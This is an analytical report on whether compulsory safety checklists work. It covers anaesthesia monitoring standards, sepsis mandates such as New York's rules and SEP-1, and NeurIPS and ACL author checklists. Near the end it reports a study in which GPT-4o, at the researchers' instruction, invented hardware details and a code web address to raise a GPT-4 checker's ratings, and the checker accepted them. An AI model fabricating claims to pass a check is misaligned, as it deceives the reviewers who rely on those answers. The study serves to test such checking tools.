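The people who wrote the rules were also colleagues of those who would have to follow them. The committee had a member from each of Harvard's five main teaching hospitals and one from a smaller hospital. Every head of department had to approve the rules, with the agreement of most of the department's clinicians. According to Hornbein's summary, doctors also faced the prospect of outsiders imposing less palatable rules, so writing their own was partly a way to keep control. Matching Michigan, by contrast, suffered from staff distrust of the government agency behind it. Who writes the rules therefore seems to matter, but no study compared the same monitoring rules written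 by insiders and by outsiders.

Premium discounts came too late to explain why the profession adopted its standards. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes the first discount agreement, which Massachusetts approved in 1987. Anaesthetists who followed the ASA standards and used oximetry and capnography where appropriate received 15% or 20% off, depending on the type of policy. On the $20,210 premium charged from July 1988, a 20% discount was worth about $4,000 a year. Insurers in several other states offered up to 25%.

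These discounts may have encouraged doctors to use the two instruments before the ASA required them. But in early 1987 Pierce predicted that manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country by the end of 1988. Some discounts also rewarded a promise, such as the Massachusetts one, which Pierce describes as going to anaesthetists "promising to utilize" the monitors whenever possible. Alabama's insurer also asked anaesthetists to document their use of the monitors, but this is still only recorded compliance.

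The oximeter had an advantage over checks such as the surgical time-out, which guard against very rare errors, because its users could see it catch problems. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* (Cooper, 1992) reports that in an Australian incident-reporting scheme, monitors detected the problem in 33% of the first 500 incidents and 45% of the third 500. The oximeter gave the first warning in 70% of the incidents that a monitor detected.

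### Eleven accidents in a million anaesthetics

In 1989 Eichhorn published a count of serious accidents at Harvard's nine hospitals. The count covered patients who were healthy or had only mild illness. As Islam and Auerbach summarise it, the hospitals gave just over a million anaesthetics between 1976 and 1988 and had 11 major accidents during surgery due solely to anaesthesia. Eichhorn judged eight of these preventable, because the patient had not received enough ventilation or oxygen. Only one of the 11 accidents happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985.

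The difference in accident rates was not statistically significant. Suppose that a quarter of the anaesthetics came after the change, since the later period covers about a quarter of the years. If the standards had no effect, each accident had a one-in-four chance of falling in that period. The chance that no more than one of the 11 would do so is

$$0.75^{11} + 11 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^{10} \approx 0.20$$

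If the standards had no effect, a result this good would therefore still occur about one time in five. For the eight preventable accidents, the only ones the standards could have affected, the chance is about 37%. Those eight include the later accident, which happened in August 1985, one month after the standards took effect. Eichhorn says monitoring would have prevented it.

Pierce (1989) gives a more striking figure in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*: no catastrophes in some 280,000 Harvard anaesthetics since August 1985. But that count starts just after the last accident, so it omits the one that occurred under the standards.

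It is also hard to judge afterwards whether monitoring would have prevented an accident. Frederick Cheney, a leader of the ASA's study of malpractice claims, described an experiment in which 112 reviewers read cases whose outcomes researchers had altered. The reviewers were much more likely to call the care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. Reviewers also showed poor agreement on whether monitors would have prevented individual complications. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) has the same weakness, because it relied on anaesthetists to make this judgment about 1,175 closed claims.

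Eichhorn considers falling insurance costs better proof. Premiums for Harvard's anaesthetists dropped by 66% between 1986 and 1991, and insurers do not cut prices without a financial reason. But part of the fall had nothing to do with anaesthesia. Holzer (1989), writing for Harvard's insurance programme in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, reports that the 33% cut in 1989 included a reduction for every specialty.

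Claims had also begun to improve before the standards existed. According to Wood's *Anesthesia Claims Decrease*, which uses data from the insurer St. Paul, anaesthetists reported 39% more claims than the average doctor in 1979. By 1985 the gap was 4.7%, and St. Paul lowered its risk rating for anaesthetists that July, the month Harvard's standards took effect. Estimated American deaths from general anaesthesia had also fallen, from about 5,000 a year in the 1970s to around half that in an assessment published in 1985. New Jersey's insurers cut premiums in early 1990, less than six months after the state's own standards came into force, which was too soon for the standards to have affected many claims. *Insurance Premiums Cut in New Jersey* (Moss, 1990) reports that one insurer expected the standards to bring further reductions later.

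The severity of claims is better evidence for monitoring. Anaesthesia claims were still unusually catastrophic when Wood wrote in 1986. Pierce reports that anaesthesia accounted for about 3.5% of malpractice claims and 11% of their cost in the 1970s. By 1989, it accounted for 3.5% of claims but only 3.6% of cost at St. Paul. In Massachusetts, the state-controlled insurer averaged six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen, then had none between January 1988 and March 1989. A gap that long is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standards, the oximeters and the capnographs arrived at nearly the same time, along with better training and safer drugs, so these figures cannot show how much each contributed. Pierce gave the standards and monitors much of the credit, but acknowledged that the causes were "hotly debated".

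### The Danish trial of pulse oximetry

Jakob Moller and colleagues tested the oximeter by itself in a Danish trial published in 1993. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have oximetry or not, both during the operation and in the recovery room.

Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximetry group. They responded by giving more oxygen in the recovery room, among other changes. During surgery, they saw signs of a poor blood supply to the heart in 12 patients with oximetry and 26 without. (Islam and Auerbach's summary has this result the wrong way round.)

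Oximetry did not measurably improve outcomes after surgery. Complications occurred in 10% of the oximetry group and 9.4% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups had the same number of deaths in hospital and the same median stay of five days. Randomisation should have made the groups similar, so patients in the control group presumably had low oxygen about as often, mostly without anyone noticing, and they recovered just as well.

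Anaesthetists liked the device anyway. In questionnaires at the five departments involved, 80% said they felt more secure using it, and 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event or complication. Experts can evidently embrace a safety step without evidence that it improves outcomes, if they can see it do something they consider useful. Their confidence is weak evidence of benefit, though, because an anaesthetist who corrects a patient's low oxygen sees the patient wake up well, but can't see that most such patients would have done so without the alarm.

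According to Cooper's 1992 report, Moller responded to the disappointing result by saying that the trial was far too small to detect an effect on the worst outcomes. Anaesthesia contributed to death in 0.034% of patients, or about seven people in the trial. Researchers would need about a million patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in such deaths, and 500,000 to detect the same reduction in heart attacks, which affected 0.15% of patients.

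The reply is sound for rare catastrophes. Before the standards, Harvard had about seven preventable accidents in some 750,000 anaesthetics. At that rate, the 10,400 or so Danish patients without oximetry would have had

$$10{,}400 \times \frac{7}{750{,}000} \approx 0.1$$

such accidents between them. The trial could not have shown a benefit even if oximetry prevented every one.

The trial was large enough to show that any reduction in overall complications must have been tiny. With two groups of about equal size, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the complication rate runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. The trial provides little evidence about Harvard's original rules, because it compared patients with and without one device and did not test whether an anaesthetist should stay in the room.

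Moller still considered randomised trials the best method and proposed international ones limited to higher-risk patients, such as those over 60 or with heart disease. American hospitals could hardly have taken part, because the ASA had already made oximetry compulsory, which, as Keats had pointed out, ruled out a control group.

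## Sepsis protocols: a legal mandate, and a protocol doctors were right to doubt

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million American adults are treated for it in hospitals each year and over 250,000 die, according to *New Recommendations to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2023), a statement from SHEA, a society of hospital infection specialists. Many hospitals treat sepsis with a bundle, a set of steps that staff have to complete by a deadline. Unlike most items on the surgical checklist, these steps specify how to treat the patient.

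*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) lists the steps that New York State has required since 2013. Timing starts when staff begin the protocol.

| Deadline | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Take blood for culture before giving antibiotics | Identifies the microbe |
| 3 hours | Measure lactate in the blood | A high level can reveal shock that nobody has noticed |
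| 3 hours | Give broad-spectrum antibiotics | Treats many possible infections before the culture result arrives |
| 6 hours | Give 30 ml of fluid per kg of body weight, if blood pressure is low or lactate is at least 4 mmol per litre | Restores circulation |
| 6 hours | Give drugs that raise blood pressure, if fluid has not done so | Restores circulation |
| 6 hours | Measure lactate again | Shows whether treatment is working |

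### One hospital's result becomes a guideline

A more elaborate protocol, early goal-directed therapy, came from a single hospital in Detroit. More than half of the hospital's patients with severe sepsis or septic shock (sepsis with failing circulation) had been dying, according to *Early goal-directed therapy in severe sepsis and septic shock*. In 1997 a team led by the emergency physician Emanuel Rivers began a randomised trial of the protocol.

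Staff inserted a central line to measure how much oxygen remained in the blood returning to the heart. For six hours they adjusted treatment to reach three targets, which *Advanced Hemodynamic Management in Patients with Septic Shock* sets out. They gave fluid until pressure in the central veins reached 8 to 12 mmHg, and drugs to keep average arterial pressure between 65 and 90 mmHg. If the returning blood was still less than 70% saturated with oxygen, they transfused red cells or gave drugs to strengthen the heartbeat.

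In *Early goal-directed therapy in the treatment of severe sepsis and septic shock* (2001), Rivers and colleagues reported results for 263 patients. In the group treated with the protocol, 30.5% died in hospital, compared with 46.5% in the group given standard treatment. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, so its 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 4 to 28 percentage points. The emergency staff knew which treatment each patient was getting, although the doctors who took over later did not.

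Two international specialist societies recommended the protocol, based primarily on this one trial, in guidelines published in 2004 and updated in 2008 and 2012 (*Management of septic shock*). It was officially the standard of care for more than a decade, but many doctors did not adopt it. *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock* (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015) reports that they doubted one hospital's result would hold elsewhere, thought the protocol was complicated and needed a lot of staff and equipment, and worried that some of its components could do harm.

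### Three trials find no benefit

Researchers in the United States, Australasia and England then ran three large trials comparing the protocol with usual care, in which doctors treated patients as they thought best. The trials used matching methods so that the researchers could later pool the data.

| Trial | Where | Patients | Died, protocol | Died, usual care | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
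| Rivers (2001) | One Detroit hospital | 263 | 30.5% | 46.5% | In hospital |
| ProCESS (2014) | 31 US emergency departments | 1,341, including a third group | 21.0% | 18.9% | In hospital, within 60 days |
| ARISE (2014) | 51 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,600 | 18.6% | 18.8% | Within 90 days |
| ProMISe (2015) | 56 English hospitals | 1,260 | 29.5% | 29.2% | Within 90 days |

The ProCESS figures come from *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* (Gupta, Hartigan and colleagues, 2015), and the ARISE figures come from NEJM Journal Watch. The third group in ProCESS followed a simpler protocol that did not require a central line, and it did no better than the usual-care group either.

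In the English trial, the relative risk of death was 1.01, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.20. That rules out a reduction of more than 15%, whereas the Detroit trial had reported a reduction of about a third. Superficial compliance does not explain the English result, because staff carried out the protocol well, with adherence between 86% and 95% depending on the measure.

The protocol also made care more intensive. In England, 92% of patients on the protocol received a central line, compared with 51% under usual care, and 8.8% received red-cell transfusions in the first six hours, compared with 3.8%. Patients on the protocol spent slightly longer in intensive care and had worse organ-failure scores after six hours. Serious adverse events were about equally common in the two groups, so there was no clear harm, but the extra treatment had no detectable benefit.

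### Had usual care caught up?

Defenders of the protocol can reply that it had already changed ordinary practice. By the later trials, doctors were looking for sepsis earlier and treating it faster, so control patients no longer received the same care as Detroit's control patients had in the 1990s. Data from Mouncey and colleagues support part of this argument. Every patient in the English trial had received antibiotics before randomisation, and the typical patient had received about two litres of fluid. In the protocol group, the first reading of oxygen saturation in blood returning to the heart averaged 70%, which was already the protocol's target.

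But the later patients also seem to have been less ill. Those in England had lower lactate levels and lower scores on a standard measure of severity than Rivers's patients. Better antibiotic treatment is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, because more than 94% of patients in both Detroit groups had received prompt, adequate antibiotics. The original estimate may also have been too high, as estimates from small trials with striking results often are.

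If the protocol no longer helped because usual care had adopted its methods, it should still have helped in hospitals whose usual care resembled it least. The pooled analysis of 3,723 patients at 138 hospitals found no benefit in hospitals that tended to use less fluid or fewer blood-pressure drugs, and none among patients with worse shock. This is only a partial test because, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, all the patients had received early antibiotics and fluids. The trials therefore cannot show whether the full protocol saved lives in Detroit in 1997, or what it would do where basic sepsis care is poor.

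NIHR Evidence's *An emergency department protocol to restore circulation doesn't improve outcomes* concludes that some parts of the protocol probably help and belong in usual care, but that it is unclear which. The sceptics were right that hospitals giving prompt basic treatment did not need the whole protocol, but the trials did not support delaying antibiotics.

### New York's mandate

In April 2012 Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old from New York, cut his arm in a gym class and fell ill. Neither his paediatrician nor emergency department staff recognised that he had sepsis, and he died within days. His parents campaigned for new rules, as *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* describes, and in 2013 New York State issued what became known as Rory's Regulations.

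Every acute-care hospital had to adopt a sepsis protocol, train its staff to use it, and report both adherence and deaths to the state. Hospitals could write their own protocols as long as they included the required steps, much as Michigan's intensive-care units wrote their own checklists around five fixed precautions. The state audited records at a randomly chosen tenth of hospitals and told hospitals about problems with their data. It also publicly names hospitals whose death rates are higher or lower than expected.

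Seymour and colleagues used the reported data to study whether speed mattered for 49,331 emergency patients at 149 hospitals between April 2014 and June 2016. All the three-hour steps were completed on time for 82.5% of them. Each extra hour taken to complete the steps was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital (interval 2% to 5%). Each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was also associated with 4% higher odds, but slower completion of the fluid step was not associated with significantly more deaths.

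The comparison was not randomised. Doctors may treat obvious cases faster, and well-run hospitals may be quicker and also better in other ways. The fluid result is especially hard to interpret, because the sickest patients tend to get fluid soonest and are also the most likely to die. The study also cannot show whether the mandate helped, because every hospital in it was already subject to the rules.

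*Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality* (Kahn, Davis and colleagues, 2019) compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no sepsis mandate at the time. It used discharge records for 1,012,410 sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals from January 2011 to September 2015. In-hospital mortality within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states.

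The researchers then estimated how far each group had departed from its own earlier trend, adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. By the tenth quarter after the rules began, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected relative to the other states, with an interval from 1.0 to 5.4. New York had about 75,000 sepsis admissions a year in this period, so a reduction of that size would mean

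$$75{,}000 \times 0.032 = 2{,}400$$

fewer deaths in hospital a year.

Kahn and colleagues' study of New York is the strongest evidence so far, among the clinical studies considered here, that a mandate can help. New York's rules applied to hospitals whether or not their doctors wanted them, whereas South Carolina's programme involved only hospitals that volunteered. The study also used other states to give a rough estimate of what would have happened without the rules, while Ontario's study of its surgical checklist had no comparison group outside the province. Kahn and colleagues published their analysis plan before receiving the final data, which gave them less room to choose a favourable method, and they counted deaths from discharge records, not from the reports that hospitals sent the state to show compliance.

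### What else could explain New York's fall

The estimated benefit depends on the statistical model. In the raw figures, New York's death rate fell by 1.4 percentage points more than the other states' did, while the model's ten quarterly estimates average 2.2 points. The estimates are probably higher because New York's death rate had been falling more slowly than the other states' before 2013. The model assumes that this slower decline would have continued, which makes New York's later improvement look larger. When the researchers compared New York only with states that had similar earlier trends, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant.

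The timing also casts a little doubt on whether the rules caused the benefit. The model already shows a benefit of 2.0 points for April to June 2013, although the state issued the rules only in May. Hospitals may have prepared in advance, and moving the starting date back by six months gave similar results. But something else may have begun to improve New York's sepsis care around then.

New York also started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the rules may mainly have corrected relatively poor care. If so, a state with better hospitals would gain less.

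A campaign against sepsis may also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone, but this does not easily explain why New York improved more than the other states. The number of cases New York's hospitals reported to the state did rise substantially, but in the discharge records, quarterly sepsis admissions rose by about 21% in New York and 24% in the other states.

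Deaths after discharge are harder to rule out. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals* points out that a hospital's death rate depends partly on how often it transfers patients elsewhere. New York's hospitals had reason to care about that rate because the state published it. Kahn and colleagues found no increase in discharges to nursing homes and similar facilities, but they could not count deaths outside hospital.

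None of these problems convincingly explains the whole fall, and the rules probably saved lives, though perhaps fewer than 2,400 a year. The state required training, local protocols, public reporting and the treatment steps all at once, so it is unknown which part of the policy was responsible.

### The federal measure

In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs America's public health insurance for older people, introduced a national measure called SEP-1. Its steps are close to New York's, but hospitals have three hours instead of six to give the fluid, and doctors must also document that they reassessed the patient's circulation. At first, hospitals had to report their compliance, but their payments did not depend on how well they complied.

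SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so a patient's care fails if staff miss one required step. If a patient needed seven steps and staff performed each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, the care would pass only about half the time:

$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

*State-level hospital compliance* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) reports that average compliance was 49% in the first public data, from 2017. This does not mean that half the patients went untreated.

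Infectious-disease doctors objected mainly that SEP-1 would lead to needless antibiotics. Sepsis is hard to distinguish from other illnesses in its first hours, and a deadline encourages doctors to treat before they are sure. Unnecessary broad-spectrum antibiotics can cause side effects and help resistant bacteria spread. A similar rule had already led to needless antibiotics, according to an editor's note published with Kahn and colleagues' study. The Joint Commission had required hospitals to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours. Doctors then misdiagnosed more patients with pneumonia and gave them antibiotics they did not need, and the commission revised the rule.

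The fixed dose of fluid is also controversial. It comes to 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient, and too much fluid can build up in the lungs. This is more likely in patients with congestive heart failure, which about a fifth of the New York patients had. A doctor who hesitates to give such a patient the full dose has a reason that colleagues can check.

In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals from 2013 to 2017. They identified patients from vital signs and test results, which change less over time than doctors' readiness to diagnose sepsis. Lactate testing jumped when SEP-1 began. The share of patients who died in hospital or went to hospice care was 20.3% before and 20.4% after.

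Deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2%, but discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%. A study that counted only deaths in hospital would have reported an improvement.

The study does not prove that SEP-1 was useless. The adjusted odds ratio for an immediate change was 0.94, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.29, so the data do not exclude a benefit as large as New York's. The study also had no comparison group, because the measure was national. A separate study of 11 Pennsylvania hospitals also found no effect on deaths, and its authors included Jeremy Kahn and Christopher Seymour, who led the two New York studies. That makes bias against SEP-1 a less likely explanation for the result, although Chanu Rhee had publicly urged caution about sepsis mandates since 2014.

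The evidence on antibiotics is mixed. Rhee and colleagues found that broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising before SEP-1 and did not accelerate afterwards, but other studies linked the measure to an increase. In New York, infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a common consequence of antibiotic use, fell relative to the other states. That is reassuring about patients who had sepsis, but the study left out the critics' main concern, patients whom doctors treated for sepsis by mistake.

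Rhee and colleagues suggest that New York did better because it required measures beyond reporting, such as local protocols and staff education. This fits the veterans' hospitals, where a mandate came with training and coaching. But the two sepsis policies also started at different times, and researchers studied them in different ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In August 2023, CMS announced that SEP-1 would count towards hospitals' payments. Sepsis Alliance's *Patient Advocates Applaud SEP-1's Adoption into the CMS VBP Program* (2023) welcomed the decision, arguing that the measure keeps hospital leaders and clinicians alert to sepsis. In October, a coalition of medical societies led by the Infectious Diseases Society of America asked CMS to retire the measure instead.

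The change took effect with the payment year that began in October 2025, despite further unfavourable research that year. Becker's Hospital Review's *SEP-1 does not affect mortality, study suggests* describes a February 2025 review of 17 observational studies that found limited evidence of fewer deaths. The same publication's *Another study questions SEP-1 bundle* describes a March study of 590 patients at four academic hospitals, 56.8% of whom received care that met the measure. That study also found little or no link with survival.

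### Changing a compulsory rule

CMS regularly revises SEP-1. Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026), a notice to hospitals, announced a May 2026 session on the changes in version 5.18a and the reasons for them. Revision lets the agency correct definitions and exceptions, but the medical societies had raised the more basic question of whether the measure should exist at all.

A mandate may make hospitals slower to drop a step, even after good evidence shows it is unnecessary. ProCESS reported in 2014 that patients did not need the Detroit protocol's central-line monitoring. The share of sepsis patients who received a central line fell from 48.0% to 43.2% in Kahn and colleagues' comparison states, but only from 37.3% to 35.6% in New York. New York did not require a central line, but hospitals had to adopt their protocols while guidelines still recommended the Detroit approach, and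 some may have written it in. The other states also had more lines to give up, so this is only weak evidence. The lines matter because each one carries the infection risk that the Michigan programme was trying to reduce.

Doctors' resistance also helped make the English trial possible. ProMISe recruited only hospitals that did not routinely use the Detroit protocol with continuous oxygen monitoring. If England had made that protocol compulsory when the guidelines first recommended it, no hospitals would have qualified. Arthur Keats raised the same problem about compulsory monitors in anaesthesia. A regulator can avoid this problem by testing a doubtful step before requiring it everywhere, or by introducing it site by site in random order.

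The objections to the Detroit protocol were worth testing because they were specific. Doctors named the weakness in the evidence and the components they thought risky, and a trial could show whether they were wrong. When experts object to a protocol, a regulator could treat its steps separately rather than drop all of them, since New York's results suggest that dropping the whole protocol could lead to more deaths. In New York, delayed antibiotics were associated with more deaths but delayed fluid was not, so a regulator could keep the antibiotic deadline while researchers randomise patients to different amounts of fluid.

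## Checklists AI researchers and engineers have been asked to complete

None of the studies of the compulsory forms that AI experts fill in measured whether the forms prevented any harm. Researchers who study sepsis rules can count deaths, but nobody has a comparable count for these forms, so the research mostly covers what people write on them and what they think of them. The forms also concern research papers and ordinary products, where the harm at stake is usually smaller than in a decision to release a powerful new model.

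These checklists are the most direct evidence of how AI experts respond to a compulsory form. The best-documented case is NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which changed what it required of authors in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### Sharing code in 2019

Machine-learning results can be hard to reproduce, often because researchers leave out details or do not publish their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how NeurIPS tried to fix this by requiring researchers to complete a reproducibility checklist when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. Sharing code was voluntary, although the organisers said they expected it for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Some researchers objected that their data were confidential or their software proprietary, which was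 sometimes a sound objection, and the voluntary policy allowed for it.

Fewer than half of accepted papers came with code in 2018, compared with 74.4% in 2019. The programme had no control group, and code sharing may have been spreading anyway. At ICML, another large machine-learning conference, 67% of accepted papers came with code in 2019 under a separate policy that encouraged it.

The benefits of the compulsory checklist were less clear. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a paper, and Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. The researchers could check one answer against what reviewers saw. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been true, since a reviewer can easily overlook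 an attachment.

Researchers said that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, did not apply to 36% of submissions. But they also said that 89% of submissions described how the experiments were run, so at least a quarter must have reported experiments for which the researchers saw no need for error bars. Some may have had good reasons, but answering "not applicable" also lets an expert skip a step they consider unnecessary.

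### A compulsory statement about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required each paper to include a broader impact statement covering its possible consequences for society, both good and bad, a subject less familiar to most authors than their own research. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable".

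| Subject area | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

NeurIPS had told researchers doing very theoretical work that they could say a statement was not applicable, and about four in ten opt-outs came from theory and optimisation papers. Even so, three quarters of theory papers included a statement. The short statements are not good evidence of indifference either, because the example NeurIPS provided was only 191 words long.

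The content of the statements is better evidence of how seriously authors took them. For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of them closely. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others counted technical improvements as their impact without saying how these would affect anyone. Some wrote that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", repeating a sentence that NeurIPS had offered as an option. In 9% of the statements, authors said or implied that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 10%, authors described possible or indirect consequences of theoretical work. The exemption therefore depended heavily on each author's view of what theory can lead to.

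Other authors took the task seriously. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, had the longest statement, which covered misuse, fairness and energy use in 4,337 words. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, which most research teams could not have arranged.

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, the respondents saw the statement as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said thinking the question through was the most valuable part.

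Authors had little to gain from doing more. Ashurst and colleagues point out that NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statements and gave little guidance on writing them. NeurIPS said in its advice to authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that a short, harmless paragraph was the safest choice.

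### The checklist since 2021

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The new checklist combined questions on reproducibility, ethics and possible harm to society. The chairs tested it on volunteers first and put it in the paper template, hoping that authors would consider the questions early.

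Authors could answer "no", and the chairs told reviewers to reward honesty about limitations. This removed one reason to give a false "yes", a reason Canadian nurses had when a manager would question an incomplete surgical checklist. But the chairs also made it harder to discuss harm at length, because any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit, unlike the 2020 statements. They allowed one extra page, but authors could use it for anything.

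In its advice to authors, NeurIPS (2025) still required the checklist but no separate section on broader impact, and NeurIPS (2026) kept both rules in its handbook. Authors should nonetheless consider possible harm to society. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason for rejection, but NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist.

Some checklist requirements have become stricter since 2021, when authors could choose whether to justify their answers and whether to publish the checklist with an accepted paper. Under the template reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), they must justify every answer in a sentence or two, even "not applicable", and the checklist appears with the published paper. Reviewers and readers can check these justifications, but the automatic penalty applies only to a missing form, so it can get nearly everyone to submit the form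 without affecting how carefully they answer.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examines 3,124 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a conference on natural language processing. The form is largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. Authors complied more with the questions on reproducibility than with those on ethics and social impact, and over half disregarded the question about risks. They apparently knew that their answers would be public, so publicity alone was not enough to make them comply. The study attributes this to the form, which gives authors no incentive to reflect. Some papers may have had no risks worth discussing, but that is unlikely to be true of more than half.

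Questions about reproducibility have worked better. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist for language-processing conferences. They found evidence that researchers reported more about their experiments after the checklist was introduced, including the settings used to train their models. Researchers know how to supply such details, and reviewers can see whether they are missing. It is harder for researchers to predict how strangers might misuse a method, and harder for reviewers to recognise a poor answer.

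Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Better papers probably justify more "yes" answers, so this does not show that reviewers rewarded the answers themselves. But an author who notices the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" in doubtful cases, whatever the organisers say about honesty.

### A language model checks the answers

In 2024, NeurIPS authors could have GPT-4 review their checklist before they submitted a paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and justification, then gave written advice and judged whether the answer needed improvement. Participation was voluntary, and only the submitting authors saw the feedback.

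A total of 539 people registered, and the assistant received 234 submissions covering 184 different papers. Every submission got at least 8 "needs improvement" ratings out of 15, and more than half got 12 or more. Of the 63 people who answered the follow-up survey, about 70% said the advice was useful and about 70% said they would change something. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 cited inaccuracy and 14 cited excessive strictness. One author who had discussed a thought experiment received a request for details of the experimental setup.

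Of the 35 survey responses in which authors described specific changes they planned to make, 14 mentioned better justifications for checklist answers, while only 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing.

Authors submitted forty papers to the assistant more than once, so Goldberg and colleagues could compare the checklists. Authors rewrote at least one justification for 39 of the 40 papers, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. For 22 papers they changed an answer, usually only one. A longer justification may help a reviewer find the relevant passage, but it does not mean the paper improved. The researchers did not compare the papers themselves, and without a control group they could not attribute any changes to the assistant.

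They also tested whether someone could get better ratings without improving the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications in the original checklists over three rounds, using the assistant's feedback, and left the papers unchanged. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that the paper did not mention and invented a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

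An author can have a model invent justifications for checklist answers with almost no effort. The experiment does not show how often real authors cheat, because the false answers came from a model following the researchers' instructions. The assistant was also meant to help authors, not to catch cheating. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and might catch an invented hardware description, but they can also write more plausible ones. A conference that wanted to use such a tool for enforcement would need it to check claims against the paper and the code, because persuasive justifications are easy to produce.

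### What practitioners wanted from a fairness checklist

Authors get the NeurIPS checklist when their research is mostly finished. Companies can introduce checks earlier, while a team is still deciding what to build. For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues asked practitioners to help design a checklist for finding ways an AI product might harm some groups more than others.

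The 48 participants came from 12 technology companies and worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. They included 15 product or programme managers and 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers. After 14 interviews, the researchers held 27 workshops, where participants proposed changes to a draft checklist and marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams.

Most existing work on fairness depended on a few committed people and on chance. One engineer said that a colleague might happen to spot a problem, and the team would then discuss it and find a fix. Time was short, and another participant said, "I get paid to go fast." People who raised concerns worried about their careers. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process gave no one a point at which to object.

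Participants hoped that a checklist would make objecting less personal. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, and one asked how people could use such a button without being labelled a troublemaker. The button resembles the stop authority that Michigan's nurses received, which raised the same worry about what happens to the person who uses it. A participant who had seen companies introduce accessibility checks said that teams at first released products despite known problems but later held them back, and that it no longer mattered if only one person had asked for a review.

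But participants also feared that a checklist would turn a matter of judgment into procedure. One thought that highly procedural processes led to "really procedural understandings of fairness". Another recalled colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed their software was secure. If the checklist set numerical targets, teams might meet them without making the product any fairer.

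Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds. Many items are instructions to "scrutinize" something, such as the types of harm a system might cause, and are meant to start a discussion. This makes the checklist harder to game but also harder to audit, because an outsider cannot easily tell a serious discussion from a brief one.

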